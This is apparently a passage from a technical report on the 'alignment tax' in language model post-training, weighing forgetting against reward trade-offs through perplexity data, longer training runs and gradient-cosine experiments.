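Lin and colleagues treat the alignment tax as forgetting, but they define forgetting differently from the guide. They count a model as having forgotten if it does worse on general tasks after training on a specific one. Under the guide's definition, a model has forgotten only if the knowledge no longer exists inside it. A model that fails a translation test but succeeds with a better prompt would therefore show forgetting by the first definition and alignment tax by the second, even if everyone agreed on the measurements.

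Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by describing performance as underlying knowledge plus "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. In their experiments and those of Palit and colleagues, training models on new facts, without any human preferences, left knowledge hidden but intact. Recovering lost performance therefore does not show that preference training caused the loss.

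The guide's rules also conflict when applied to InstructGPT. Solved examples fully restored the SFT model's score on DROP, so that loss counts as alignment tax under the guide's rules, although imitation caused it. Examples barely improved the PPO model's translations, which points to forgetting. The guide also lists weaker multilingual ability after English-only fine-tuning as a symptom of forgetting. But according to the guide, the alignment tax arises mainly during preference optimization, when most of the translation loss appeared.

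A researcher using the base-model rule can mistake a suppressed ability for a destroyed one. They would conclude that Wang and colleagues' Llama model had forgotten answers, when it had learned to explain how to look them up instead of giving them.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Altaf's results show how the perplexity rule can fail:

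| Qwen3-0.6B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.1 | 59.5% |
| With random noise in the weights | 33.1 | 4–6% |
| After real post-training | 50.1 | 64.5% |

Training on chat made the model that scored best at mathematics worse at predicting plain articles, so its perplexity rose the most. The base and chat models were tested with different prompts on GSM8K, so the 5-point gain is approximate. But the post-trained model clearly kept its mathematical ability despite the large rise in perplexity.

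The guide also attributes the alignment tax to the KL penalty, which it says keeps a model from using its full ability, and recommends weakening the penalty. But stronger penalties did not worsen the losses in reading comprehension in OpenAI's or Lin and colleagues' experiments, which counts against this account.

### Training for much longer

The fifth experiment continues training well beyond the usual stopping point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts that an omitted attribute will end at its minimum, so the trade-off form of the Goodhart explanation suggests that translation performance should keep falling toward its minimum. But ordinary forgetting might level off once the model has learned the new task.

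In practice, the shape of the curve is hard to interpret. A KL penalty stops the model at a finite distance from its starting point, so even a real trade-off can level off before scores reach the floor. Without a penalty, overoptimization can fill answers with repeated phrases, which lowers scores on nearly every benchmark. Forgetting does not always level off either. Palit and colleagues' experiments showed slow erosion.

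*Agentic-OPD* (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching, and saved a checkpoint every five steps for 500 steps. Throughout the run, the model lacked abilities it had shown at other checkpoints. The reward covered this kind of task, so omission does not explain the losses. The paper also cites earlier work on mathematics in which forgetting of abilities gained during training ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, under both imitation and reinforcement learning.

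A more useful version would keep training after the reward stops rising. If translation performance falls only while the reward rises, the model could be trading translation performance for reward. If it keeps falling for thousands of updates with no further gain in reward, a trade-off cannot explain the later decline, but random noise in the updates or neglect of translation during training could.

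### Comparing gradients

The last experiment measures the conflict directly. Researchers calculate one gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the reward fastest, and another for the benchmark, for instance the direction that makes reference translations more likely. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For a small step along the reward gradient,

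change in benchmark ≈ step size × length of reward gradient × length of benchmark gradient × cosine

A negative cosine means that the step harms translation. Both the trade-off form and interference predict this, so the sign alone cannot separate them. Researchers also need to measure the cosine between the translation gradient and the gradient for imitating ordinary chat answers. If imitation opposes translation just as strongly, the reward is not the source of the conflict.

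A cosine near zero is hard to interpret in a large model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of only about 0.006 across all parameters, even where there were significant correlations. That is about 200 times the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of a billion weights, which is 1/√1,000,000,000, or about 0.00003. Gradients from unrelated text would be a fairer baseline, because real gradients are not random directions.

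An average over the whole network can also hide local conflicts. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore calculates a score for each attention head, a small component that moves information between positions in a text:

conflict = (1 − cosine) / 2

A score of 0 means that improving safety and improving general ability require the same change to that head, 0.5 means that the changes are unrelated, and 1 means that they are opposed. The same calculation would work for reward and translation.

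Sun and colleagues improved the balance between safety and general ability by removing the conflicting part of each update, which suggests such conflicts cause some of the loss. Large updates can still do damage after this removal, because the formula above holds only for small ones.

Changing the step size can separate these two kinds of damage. According to *SAVeR²*, the loss from conflicting gradients grows in proportion to the step size, while its bound on the remaining loss grows with the square of the step size. If researchers halve the step size and double the number of steps, the model travels about as far. The total loss from conflict should then stay about the same, while a loss proportional to the square should halve. If translation improves a lot with smaller steps and the reward is unchanged, the model did not need to lose that ability to earn the reward.
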